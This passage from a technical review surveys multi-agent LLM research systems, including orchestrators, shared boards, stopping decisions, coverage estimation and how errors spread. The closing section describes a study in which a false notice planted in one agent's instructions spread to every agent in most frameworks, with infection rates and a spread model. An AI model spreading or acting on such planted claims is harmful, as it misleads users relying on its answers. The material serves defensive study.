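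The Searchers can't read the graph, so it isn't a shared workboard. They are isolated workers, and only the Navigator knows what is missing.

*Argus* compares this with independent parallel runs on BrowseComp, using three different models as Searchers:

| Searcher | One Searcher | Majority vote of 8 | Model merges 8 answers | Argus, starting with 1 | Argus, starting with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
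| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B | 55.0% | 56.2% | 56.5% | 62.2% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 68.0% | 78.5% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 70.2% | 67.0% | 73.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |

Starting with eight Searchers, Argus beat the better of the two parallel methods by 8.6 to 18 points. The comparison favours Argus in two ways. It counts only the initial Searchers, although Argus sends out more in later rounds. The voting results are also unusually weak. Voting among eight runs raised the first Searcher's score by 1.2 points and lowered the scores of the other two, whereas Zhou and colleagues gained 10 points from only four runs on a different set of questions.

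Another test kept the searches the same and changed what the Navigator saw when it wrote the answer. With the findings and claims as plain text, it scored 69.3 percent. Adding the links between them raised the score to 72.0 percent, and adding labels to the links and claims raised it to 74.5 percent. The graph's format accounts for 5.2 points of the Navigator's 18-point lead over a model that merges eight answers. The other 12.8 points could come from the targeted searches, the additional searching, or the Navigator's training.

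The Navigator learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward meant to favour useful follow-up searches:

reward = after + 0.5 × (after − before), limited to between 0 and 1.

Here "before" and "after" are another model's scores for the Navigator's answers without and with the follow-up searches. If the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the reward is 0.7, and if it stays at 0.6, the reward is 0.6. But if the scoring model gives only 0 or 1, the limit cancels the bonus, so an answer that the follow-up corrected earns 1, the same as one that was right all along. The bonus can therefore affect the reward only on questions with partial scores.

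Adding more initial Searchers kept improving results. With 64 initial Searchers, the first version reached 86.2 percent on BrowseComp and used 25.6 million tokens per question, compared with 0.4 million for a single Searcher. That total is exactly 64 times 0.4 million, so it may leave out the follow-up searches. The Navigator read only about 21,500 tokens of the graph to write its answer.

### HTN-Orchestrate: sending gaps back to the planner

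Some gaps arise because the task was divided wrongly, and more workers on the same subtasks won't help. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can discard its plan and write another. A Planner keeps a tree of subtasks, and each subtask at the bottom gets its own orchestrator with up to three workers at a time. If a worker's report reveals a gap, that orchestrator can send out another worker straight away.

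Each orchestrator returns a summary and marks the subtask as resolved or unresolved. Later subtasks can go ahead either way, using whatever partial evidence there is. The system therefore distinguishes between workers stopping and workers finding the answer.

If the whole question remains unresolved, a recovery step collects the facts the workers established, each with a quotation and a source. It also lists the missing links and the reason the last attempt stopped. The Planner uses this to build a new tree. Deng and colleagues allow one such rebuild per question.

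To answer one question, the system had to identify the third song listed in a music blog post, but its first search didn't find the post. The new plan kept the candidate albums, the blog's regular weekday features and the posts already ruled out, and added a search based on the weekly feature. The workers then found the post and the correct song, "Serial Killer" by Tobin Sprout. Without the new plan, the system answered "Silent Night" instead.

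On all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, the system scored 89.73 percent. A simpler team, in which one main agent sends out parallel workers, scored 87.28 percent, and a single agent scored 73.93 percent. All three ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These scores measure the whole design, so Deng and colleagues also turned off rebuilding on a random set of 200 questions:

| Measure | With rebuilding | Without |
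|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 184 | 179 |
| Workers started per question | 23.2 | 19.0 |
| Average time per question | 58 minutes | 47 minutes |

The system rebuilt its plan on 35 questions and got 27 of them right. The version without rebuilding also answered many of these questions, so the 27 correct answers overstate the benefit. Nine questions were right only with rebuilding and four only without it. If rebuilding made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Deng and colleagues ran each question once, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

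Follow-ups within a subtask may reduce the need to rebuild the plan. When a single agent handled each bottom subtask, the system rebuilt its plan on 64 questions instead of 35.

Argus and HTN-Orchestrate mainly handle questions that have a single answer, where gaps are easier to see. If the answer must fit five clues and the candidate fits four, the fifth clue shows where to search. A list of concerts can be missing entries without any unmet clue to show it.

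### Deciding when to stop

A system that fills gaps must also decide when to stop looking, and it rarely knows how many items exist. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a test with tasks such as finding every mRNA vaccine clinical trial that began in 2024, describes knowing when to stop as perhaps the most critical ability an agent needs to make a complete list.

Models differ in when they stop searching. In *AgentHop* (2026), a test in which agents follow citations between scientific papers, GPT-5.3 Codex answered immediately after reaching the right paper on 47 percent of the questions that needed only one. On questions that needed two papers, early answers made up 34 to 44 percent of the failures of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4. Five other models, including Kimi K2.5, kept reading 54 to 62 percent of the time after they had found both papers.

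Giving agents more steps doesn't necessarily help. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested small models that kept querying a failing source. When told how many steps they had, the models tended to stop at the limit. Doubling the limit moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without improving them.

Asking the model how complete its work is doesn't solve the problem either. Kim, Lee and colleagues showed six models partly complete sets of passages and had them estimate the share found. Four did worse than if they had always guessed the average share. All six overestimated the share when almost nothing had been found, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often rated such sets as nearly complete.

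The researchers then used examples with known answers to give each estimate a margin of error wide enough to be right 90 percent of the time. For the best model, GPT-oss-120b, the margin on Wikipedia articles was 38 percentage points, so a cautious user can count on only 62 percent even when the model estimates 100 percent. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the user can count on only 26 percent. These are small or older models, and current ones may judge better.

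*Don't Stop Early* (2026) proposes defining, before each step begins, what counts as enough evidence. For a concert tour, the condition might be that two independent calendars give the same number of shows and the worker's table matches that number. The worker then has to meet this condition instead of judging whether its table seems complete, although the test is only as reliable as the calendars.

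### Estimating how much is missing

When no outside count exists, the overlap between two workers' results gives a rough estimate of how many items are missing. Suppose workers A and B do the same subtask independently. A finds 60 items, B finds 50, and 40 items are on both lists, so B found two thirds of A's items. If B's 50 items are also two thirds of all the items, the total is 75. Together they found 70 different items, so about five are missing.

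In general, if the workers find n₁ and n₂ items with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

This is the capture-recapture method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces the formula to Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930.

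The method assumes that A finding an item tells us nothing about whether B will find it. Two copies of one model that use the same search engine break this assumption, since both find the popular items and miss the obscure ones. The same counts could then come from a much longer list:

| | Popular items | Obscure items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 38 | 132 | 170 |
| Found by A | 38 | 22 | 60 |
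| Found by B | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Found by both | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Found by neither | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The formula still gives 75, but 100 items are missing instead of five. Lawrence and Giles faced this problem in 1998 when they used the overlap between search engines to estimate the size of the web, and they treated their result as a minimum. Estimating the obscure items separately gives the right answer here, 22 × 12 / 2 = 132, but that estimate depends on an overlap of two items and would be 264 with an overlap of one.

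Other problems push the estimate up. If an orchestrator gives A and B different halves of a list, they share almost nothing and the formula suggests a huge total, so the method needs workers that deliberately repeat the same subtask. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that wrong items raise the estimate too, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. Different names for the same item also raise it. If the system fails to match five of the 40 shared items, the estimate rises from 75 to 86.

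*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) uses such overlaps to estimate how much AI agents miss. In its made-up example, three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 papers for human experts, who accept 120. Of the accepted papers that the third reviewer missed, 30 were picked by the first reviewer alone, 30 by the second alone and six by both. The estimated number of acceptable papers that all three missed is therefore 30 × 30 / 6 = 150. Chang and Zhang prove that this is a minimum if, among the acceptable papers the third reviewer missed, those picked by one of the other two reviewers are at least as likely to be picked by the other. In that case, the reviewers found at most 120 of 270 acceptable papers, or 44 percent.

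They also derive a limit that could help an orchestrator decide whether to send out another worker. If the workers are interchangeable, one more will on average add no more new items than

items found by exactly one worker / number of workers so far.

Workers A and B have 30 items that only one of them found, so a third worker should add at most 15. This limit holds even if both workers favour popular items, but it doesn't apply to a worker that uses a different model or source. It also doesn't show that the list is nearly complete, because ten more copies of the same worker might all miss the same 100 items.

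Chang and Zhang's only remedy that needs no assumptions about the agents is to check a random sample of the items that none of them picked. In their example, experts would read 192 of the 800 rejected papers to estimate the number of missed ones to within 50. This works for a fixed collection, but the open web has no list of unpicked items to sample. An orchestrator could instead draw random dates from an independent concert calendar and check whether the table includes the shows on those dates, though this measures coverage only of shows the calendar lists.

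Chang and Zhang don't test their results on real agents. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to incomplete records of what agents did, and cites earlier work that applied it to security audits by language models. None of this work tests the method on workers that fill a table with information from the web.

An agent told to use capture-recapture may also fail to do so. In one task in *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an agent had to use it to estimate how many distinct documents several sources held. The agent named the method but scaled up from a small sample instead, and never used the document fingerprints it had already downloaded, which could have shown the overlap. A corrected run gave a better estimate but used more of the budget. Ordinary software could do the calculation from the workers' slots on the board, provided that two workers had covered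 the same material and the system could recognise matching items.

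## Do workers do better when they can see one another's work?

Workers that could see one another's work did better than isolated ones in most published comparisons. In the clearest exception, seeing each other's work slowed them down. Few of the comparisons change only what the workers can see, so the reasons for these results are less certain than the results themselves.

### Web2BigTable without its board

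Huang and colleagues ran Web2BigTable with and without its board and kept the other settings the same:

| Measure | With the board | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| WideSearch success rate | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| WideSearch row F1 | 63.5 | 54.8 |
| WideSearch item F1 | 80.1 | 73.5 |
| XBench-DeepSearch accuracy | 73.0 | 60.0 |

The loss of 8.7 points of row F1 is about half of what the system lost without its learned splitting rules.

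Chance probably doesn't explain the WideSearch result. Huang and colleagues don't report how much results varied across runs for the version without the board, but the full system's attempts seem to vary little, since its best-of-four success rate was 40.0%, only 1.5 points above its average. The 11-point drop equals 22 of the 200 tasks. The XBench result is weaker evidence because the test has only 100 questions, and two equally good systems would differ by 13 points or more by chance about one time in twenty.

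The cause of the drop is much less clear. Huang and colleagues say that without the board, workers repeated queries and left gaps unfilled, but they don't count the repeats or gaps in either version. They also don't report how often workers read the board.

Removing the board stopped workers from seeing one another's findings, but it also ended the orchestrator's follow-up rounds, which can fill gaps even if no worker reads another's slot. The board also holds the orchestrator's formatting instructions. If the briefs didn't repeat these, workers without the board would have made more formatting mistakes for that reason alone. The 8.7 points therefore measure the combined effect of everything the board does, and workers reading one another's slots could account for most of them or none.

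### Two blackboard studies that don't settle it

Salemi and colleagues tested their system, in which helpers volunteer answers to posted requests, on three sets of data questions. They compared it with three alternatives. One put all the files into a single prompt, and another used a search tool to pick the five most relevant files. The third had the same main agent and the same helpers, but the main agent called helpers by name. This is the closest comparison, and these are the average scores:

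| Model | Main agent assigns | Helpers volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% |

Volunteering did best with every model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it also raised the F1 score for finding the right files from 0.51 to 0.56. It took about as long as assignment but cost 1.8 times as much per question. Some of the gain may come from asking more helpers, since the main agent has only ten actions and a posted request reaches every helper at once. In one example, the three helpers who replied, out of eight, together covered all the files the question needed.

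But the helpers can't read one another's replies, so the study compares volunteering with assignment and doesn't test whether workers benefit from seeing each other's work.

Every agent in Han and Zhang's system reads the whole board. The system averaged 81.7 percent on six sets of exam-style questions. The best of the other multi-agent systems, Chateval, averaged 80.6 percent, and Qwen, one of the two models Han and Zhang's system ran on, averaged 80.1 percent by itself with step-by-step reasoning. Chateval's agents debate, so they also see one another's messages, and the gap of about one point between the two systems is weak evidence of whether seeing one another's work helps.

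Han and Zhang did not test agents that couldn't read the board. They removed the control unit that picks who acts next, so each agent decided for itself whether to respond. Accuracy changed by half a point or less, but the system used three to four and a half times as many tokens. In another version, the cleaner agent marked redundant messages without deleting them, and scores fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points. This small drop fits the idea that clutter on a board does some harm.

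### Identical agents with and without sharing

A more direct test gives several copies of one model the same task and changes only whether they can communicate. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games that come without instructions. Each team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents shared a log, a list of scores and a folder of files, and had no orchestrator. Teams of five completed games in 8.0 percent of attempts, compared with 2.2 percent for the best of five independent agents. Matching the team would take 33 independent agents.

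Two of the 25 games accounted for about 86 percent of this gain. None of 64 single agents finished LP85, while teams of five finished it 65 percent of the time. On FT09, the completion rate rose from 40 to 100 percent. In most of the games, neither arrangement ever reached the end. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as five independent agents, but independent agents would have needed 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams to match their success rate.

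Park and colleagues' best example of how sharing helps comes from a task in which agents write a program to pack irregular pieces into a small rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the description in the log, rebuilt the method without looking at the code, and made it fast enough to search every orientation of each piece. A third also gave credit for touching the walls of the rectangle. The team scored 0.945, while the best of 60 agents working alone scored 0.883. Without the log, the idea would probably not have been developed beyond the first agent's program.

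Sharing didn't always help. When Park and colleagues cut each agent's budget to a fifth on two of the games, the team of five did worse than one agent with the team's total budget. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, pairs that communicated did no better than two independent attempts. Park and colleagues suggest the agents there had no reliable way to tell which intermediate result was better.

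Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran a similar test on 12 tasks, from speeding up graphics-chip programs to writing formal proofs. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, worked for 12 hours each and could post to a shared forum. On eight of the tasks, the average team beat the best of ten isolated agents. On one machine learning task, the average team scored 79.0 and the best isolated agent scored 69.1.

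These tests compare whole teams. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, looked at which kind of visibility matters. In their system, DeLM, agents claim work from a queue and post short entries to a shared log, and no agent is in charge. They timed two agents on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and compared them with one agent working alone. Then they removed one feature at a time:

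| Version | Speed with GPT-6 Astra | Speed with Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two agents, full system | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Results shared only when a subtask is finished | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Agents can't see what the other is doing | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Direct messages instead of a shared log | 1.09 | 1.03 |

When any one of these features was removed, two agents were about as fast as one. Hiding what the other agent was doing had the largest effect. Mao and colleagues explain that agents then claimed overlapping work and noticed only after both had spent time on it. In one run with visible claims, an agent read that another had started tuning the same five measurements of an optical device, so it stopped its own search and went back to a different part of the design.

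The effect on accuracy is uncertain because accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points, while the full system's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 to 13 points across three runs. Mao and colleagues also didn't test two agents that share nothing.

Two other results also suggest that sharing helps, but they are weaker evidence. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a run in which agents worked on improving the training of a small language model without sharing anything. They found separate improvements that nobody could combine, and their best result was worse than the full system's. But the isolated agents had a budget of only 50 experiments, fewer than the full system ran. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) compares many automatically generated workflows. Those with a shared-memory step scored clearly higher for 10 of 13 puzzles on the training data and for 6 of 10 on held-out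 test data. The workflows may differ in other ways too, so this is only a correlation.

### When visibility slowed the workers down

In SLA, the system with an Advisor, a worker normally sees only its own work. Zhang and colleagues tested a version in which workers could also read the record of every experiment and every other worker's current program. They continued from saved states for another 100 million tokens, with three runs of each version:

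| Task and starting point | Progress with isolated workers | Progress with full access | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small program, after 100 million tokens | 25.7 cycles saved | 14.7 cycles saved | 42.8% |
| Small program, after 200 million tokens | 27.0 cycles saved | 22.3 cycles saved | 17.4% |
| libexpat, after 70 million tokens | 2.66 points gained | 0.67 points gained | 74.8% |

Progress on libexpat also fell when runs began from the later starting point. The libexpat result in the table is fairly convincing, since the difference is more than twice the standard deviation of either version. The 17.4 percent drop could easily be chance, because it amounts to 4.7 cycles and the isolated runs had a standard deviation of 14.2.

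The largest gap came from a full run on the small program. After a billion tokens, the version with full access ended at 1,336 cycles, while three runs with isolated workers averaged 1,112. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the harm from full access builds up over time. That may be true, but they ran the full-access version only once. CORAL, whose agents also read a shared log, averaged 1,350 cycles on the same task with a standard deviation of 134. If SLA with full access varies as much, a single run could end 224 cycles above its average by chance, though not very often.

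It is also unclear why access hurt performance. Other workers' programs may have distracted the workers or drawn them toward the same ideas. But both versions had the same token budget, so reading the record left fewer tokens for experiments. The number of attempts each version made would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

In another test, the Advisor had to search the full record itself, without the software's summary. Progress fell by 23 and 69 percent on the small program and by 72 percent from the earlier starting point on libexpat. The raw record was therefore less useful than the summary even to the agent whose job is to look across all the work.

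Anthropic's early research agents distracted one another with excessive updates. Anthropic tried to fix this and other problems mainly by rewriting prompts, and doesn't measure how much harm the updates did, so the example is weaker evidence against letting workers communicate than it is often taken to be. A shared board may also distract workers less than messages do, because they can leave it unread until they need it but can't ignore a message in their context.

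### Converging too early on one idea

If workers can see the best result so far, they tend to copy it. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Across the forum posts, agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. Copying spreads good ideas quickly, but it leaves fewer agents trying something else.

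The drawback of sharing work appeared in larger teams. Wang and colleagues ran 100 agents at a time on four tasks, grouping them in different ways. Ten separate teams of ten beat a single team of 100 on all four, by 8 to 30 percent. On two tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 isolated agents.

A simple model explains part of this. Suppose the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of N attempts then scores, on average,

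μ + σ × a(N),

where a(N) is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On the machine learning task, an isolated agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The model then predicts:

| Use of 100 agents | Calculation | Expected best |
|---|---|---|
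| 100 isolated agents | 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 | 81.7 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 | 92.1 |
| One team of 100 | its own mean, since a(1) = 0 | no gain from picking the best |

Sharing raises the average result, and having several separate groups gives more chances of an unusually good one, whereas a single team of 100 gets only one chance. For 9 of the 12 tasks, the model correctly predicted whether teams of ten or isolated agents would do better.

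However, having only one chance doesn't explain why bigger teams did worse. A single team's average score fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to convergence, but agents may have lost sight of older findings, because the forum's index in teams of 64 and 100 listed only the newest posts and those an agent hadn't read. Each team size above ten also had only one to five runs.

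Other studies find that agents converge in discussions. According to *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, larger groups and denser connections make agents settle too early when they come up with ideas together. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) tries to separate the variety that agents lose by interacting from the variety that one model lacks to begin with. Its groups ended with more extreme opinions, and in 53 runs every agent that took a position ended on the same side. Three countermeasures preserved more variety, but mostly by delaying its loss about one round. Copying may have hurt Park and colleagues' agents less because they had a score to show them when the majority was wrong, which these agents lacked.

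Park and colleagues also had rules to keep the agents from converging. Each agent had to claim a distinct approach before starting, could adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and then had to keep one variation of its own. They didn't test sharing without these rules, so their results are evidence only for sharing with them.

Another remedy is to reset the agents, discarding all their conversations and every program except the best one. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, ran teams of four agents that could read one another's programs and scores. Before any reset, the teams led four isolated agents by 13 percent on one programming task and trailed slightly on another. On the second task, the agents' changes to the program shrank from about 150 lines to 30 as their histories grew. From the same stalled state, 30 more proposals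 per agent raised the team's best score by 1.4 percent without a reset and by 9.2 percent with one.

But the isolated agents also stalled, and a reset raised their best score by 7.0 percent. They had started from a higher score, so they still ended slightly ahead, at about 1.05 million points compared with 1.04 million for the team. Agents that share nothing can evidently get stuck on their own earlier ideas, and a reset helps them too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that sharing caused the team to stall.

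### What could explain the conflict?

The main comparisons differ in their tasks and in how workers get their assignments:

| Study | Task | How workers get subtasks | Effect of seeing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Tables and hard search questions | Orchestrator assigns them at the start | Better, but the board's other functions also changed |
| Mao and colleagues | Long programming tasks | Workers take them from a queue | Faster, with little clear change in accuracy |
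| Park and colleagues | Games, packing, a tiny image classifier | Workers choose their own approach | Better, if each agent has a large enough budget |
| Wang and colleagues | Optimisation and proofs | Workers choose their own approach | Better for teams of ten on 8 of 12 tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Optimisation and rewriting software | Advisor assigns them again each round | Worse |

The kind of goal may partly explain the conflict. If workers collect separate items, each has its own part of the list, and copying a good source from another worker does no harm. If they all look for one best solution, copying leaves the group with fewer ideas. The goal can't be the whole explanation, because Park, Wang and Zhang and their colleagues all had agents look for a best solution, and visibility helped in two of the three studies. The goal may still affect how large a group can get before sharing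 backfires, but none of these studies tried a large team on a collecting task.

The form of the shared information may matter more. SLA's workers could read the entire record, whereas DeLM's agents post short entries and attach files that others open only if they need them. DeLM's log stayed under 15,000 tokens on average, and reading it accounted for 2 to 18 percent of a task's cost, depending on the model and the number of agents. In *Learning to Share* (2026), parallel teams with a shared memory that stored only selected results were faster and more accurate than teams without one. Moderate changes in summary length made little difference.

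Whoever writes a summary has to guess what others will need. *Ask on Demand* (2026) argues that shared memory can lose useful details this way and pass on misleading information. In its system, an agent requests evidence from another agent's history when needed, and a small trained model decides whether the request is worth making.

The best evidence that summaries work better than raw records comes from the test of SLA's Advisor, which changed only which of the two the Advisor received. This is not direct evidence about workers, and none of these studies gave the same workers raw records in one version and summaries in another.

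It may also be better for an orchestrator to read everything and pass on what each worker needs. SLA works this way and did well. Wang and colleagues tried a similar setup, in which a manager assigned work to isolated workers and collected their reports. But on the three tasks they report, these teams did worse than both the forum teams and independent agents. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average forum team scored 76.5.

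The two studies may disagree partly because they limited different resources. Wang and colleagues gave each agent a fixed number of hours, so agents lost working time while they waited for the manager. Zhang and colleagues gave each version a fixed number of tokens, and waiting uses none. The managers also differed. SLA's Advisor starts each round with a fresh context and a summary prepared by software, and it ran on a stronger model than Wang and colleagues' manager did.

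Most of the results fit another explanation, that seeing more of one another's work helps workers that have no other source of updates. Web2BigTable's workers get one brief at the start, and the agents of Park, Wang and Mao and their colleagues have no orchestrator to update them. SLA's workers receive a new assignment each round from an Advisor that has seen all the results, so reading the raw record would add little but still use tokens. Wang and colleagues' managed teams fit less well, because workers with a forum did better even though a manager also collected reports and assigned work.

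Given the data, the kind of goal can't be the whole explanation. We can't separate the other possible explanations, because SLA's workers had a raw record, regular updates from an Advisor and a fixed token budget all at once.

### An experiment that would isolate the board

Web2BigTable would be a good system for this test, because workers already write to the board in separate slots. The experimenter would generate the orchestrator's subtasks once for each WideSearch task and reuse them in every version, so that a lucky split couldn't favour one of them. The column definitions and constraints would go into every brief. The orchestrator would read the whole board in all versions and start follow-up rounds under the same rule. Only what the workers can read would change:

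| Version | What a worker can read |
|---|---|
| Isolated | Only its own slot |
| Status | Its own slot and the checklist of who is doing what |
| Summaries | The checklist and a short summary of each worker's findings |
| Everything | The whole board |
| Dummy board | A board of the same length from an unrelated task |

Comparing the isolated version with the one that shows everything would measure the effect of visibility. The status version would show how much of that effect comes from avoiding duplicate work, as in Mao and colleagues' test. If the dummy board did as much harm as SLA's full record, the harm would probably come more from the length of what workers read than from its content.

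All versions would need the same token limit, counting tokens spent reading the board. The experimenter would also record the time taken, the number of repeated queries and pages, how often each worker read the board, and how many missing rows the follow-up rounds filled. The counts of repeated queries and filled rows would directly test Huang and colleagues' explanation.

Four runs of each task would probably be enough to detect the effect of visibility. Suppose visibility accounts for half of the 11-point drop in success rate, or 5.5 points. With one run of each of the 200 tasks, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of up to 4.7 points, so we could easily miss the effect. Four runs would cut the standard error to about 2.4 points.

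The same five versions would then have to run on a task with one best solution, such as SLA's small program, with and without an Advisor that assigns new work each round. If visibility helped only without an Advisor, the conflict would come from whether workers already had another source of information. If it hurt in both cases, the kind of task would be the better explanation.

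## How do one worker's mistakes reach the final answer?

Workers that can read one another's findings can copy the mistakes in them. But mistakes add up even when workers are isolated, because the final answer depends on every subtask.

Suppose ten workers each do one subtask and get it wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of one another. All ten are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so about 40 percent of final answers contain at least one mistake. If the orchestrator catches three quarters of the mistakes before it joins the results, each subtask has a 1.25 percent chance of adding a mistake to the final answer. The share of answers with a mistake then falls to 1 − 0.9875¹⁰, or about 12 percent.

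Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives the general formula. If n workers each err with probability p and the orchestrator catches a share d of the errors, then

P(at least one error survives) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

Banu divides this by p to get an amplification factor and proves that it can't exceed n(1 − d). In the example the factor is 8.0 without checks and 2.4 with them. But the factor compares ten subtasks with one. A single agent that did all ten subtasks at the same 5 percent error rate would also get something wrong in 40 percent of tasks. Splitting the work adds risk only if it causes new mistakes, for example when a worker misreads a short brief.

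### When the checker makes the same mistakes

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one model tend to run the same searches and rely on the same pages. If all ten workers always made mistakes together, only 5 percent of answers would contain a mistake, but every part of those answers would be wrong. The average would still be one wrong part for every two tasks.

Shared habits do more damage to the checking. Let p be the chance that a worker errs and q the chance that the checker would miss an error. Banu writes the chance that both happen as

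pq + ρ √( p(1 − p) q(1 − q) ),

where ρ is the correlation between the worker's errors and the checker's misses. With p at 5 percent and q at 25 percent, the formula gives these results for ten workers:

| Correlation | Errors the checker catches | Answers with a surviving error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 40% |

At a correlation of about 0.4, the checker misses exactly the mistakes that workers make, so it is useless. Banu doesn't measure the correlation for language models, but cites an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, which found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Checking with a different model helps if it lowers the correlation. Ordinary software, such as a program that recalculates a total, may help more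 because it doesn't make a language model's mistakes.

### What the factor of 17 measures

Kim and colleagues report that isolated agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. In the isolated design, the system joins the agents' outputs without comparing them. The 17.2 figure can't be the increase in wrong answers, because single agents failed on 53 percent of tasks on average, so no team could fail more than 1.9 times as often.

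The 17.2 is an estimate, from the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues define a separate task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they list imply even smaller values for most designs:

| Design | Factor estimated from the records | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
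|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator, with workers that also talk to each other | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 4.4 | 1.01 |

Banu warns against using 17.2 and 4.4 in the formula above. But he also describes them as ratios of failure rates, which is how Kim and colleagues define the task-level factor.

The larger factor also didn't predict performance once Kim and colleagues included their other measures of coordination (p = 0.66). This is a weak test because error amplification, like redundancy, has a single value per design, so the regression can barely separate its effect from those of other differences between the designs. In the same regression, amplification was associated with lower success on tasks where single agents already did well (p = 0.022), but this wasn't significant after they corrected for the number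 of effects tested.

Their rates for particular kinds of error say more about what an orchestrator catches:

| Kind of error | Baseline | Isolated agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out facts established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated errors in numbers | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% |
| Failures of coordination | none | 0% | 1.8% |

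The orchestrator helped most with omissions and contradictions, which it can notice by comparing reports, and less with numbers, because a wrong figure can look as plausible as the right one. On average, designs in which agents check one another's work made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than single agents, while isolated agents made 4.6 percent more. The orchestrated teams still completed no more tasks than single agents.

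### A wrong entry that others copy

In the example of the fifty companies, an isolated worker that trusts an outdated directory gets ten companies wrong. If the workers share a board, it might recommend the directory to the others as a quick source, and the old names could then spread to the answers for all fifty.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far a false statement spreads among agents. In each of six common frameworks for building multi-agent systems, they put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work.

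In the two frameworks with a central orchestrator, the infection rate was 100 percent when the false statement started with the orchestrator. When it started with a worker, the rate was 15.9 percent in one framework and 9.7 percent in the other. A worker's statement could reach the other workers only if the orchestrator repeated it, and usually it didn't. A shared board removes this filter because every worker can read the entry directly. Xie and colleagues didn't test a shared board, but the two frameworks in which agents broadcast to each other come close, and there the statement reached nearly everyone within three steps.

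They model the spread by giving each agent that repeats the false statement a separate chance β of convincing a reader. If k agents repeat it, the chance that the reader adopts it is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

For agents that broadcast to each other, the estimated chance that one source convinces a reader (β) is 0.37. At that rate, two sources convince the reader 60 percent of the time and five sources 90 percent. If four workers copy a wrong entry into their own slots, the copies look to a fifth worker like four separate confirmations. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also argues that repetition reinforces errors, especially when agents store unchecked claims and later reason from them. A board could count each source only once, as Argus's graph does.

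The model also includes a rate δ at which agents drop a false statement. The statement tends to spread at first if β × ρ(A) is greater than δ, where ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. If ten workers all read one another, ρ(A) is 9 and β × ρ(A) is about 3.3. Xie and colleagues estimate δ at only 0.025 for this arrangement, so agents rarely corrected themselves. The researchers treat the condition as a rough guide and don't claim that it predicts the risk in a working system.

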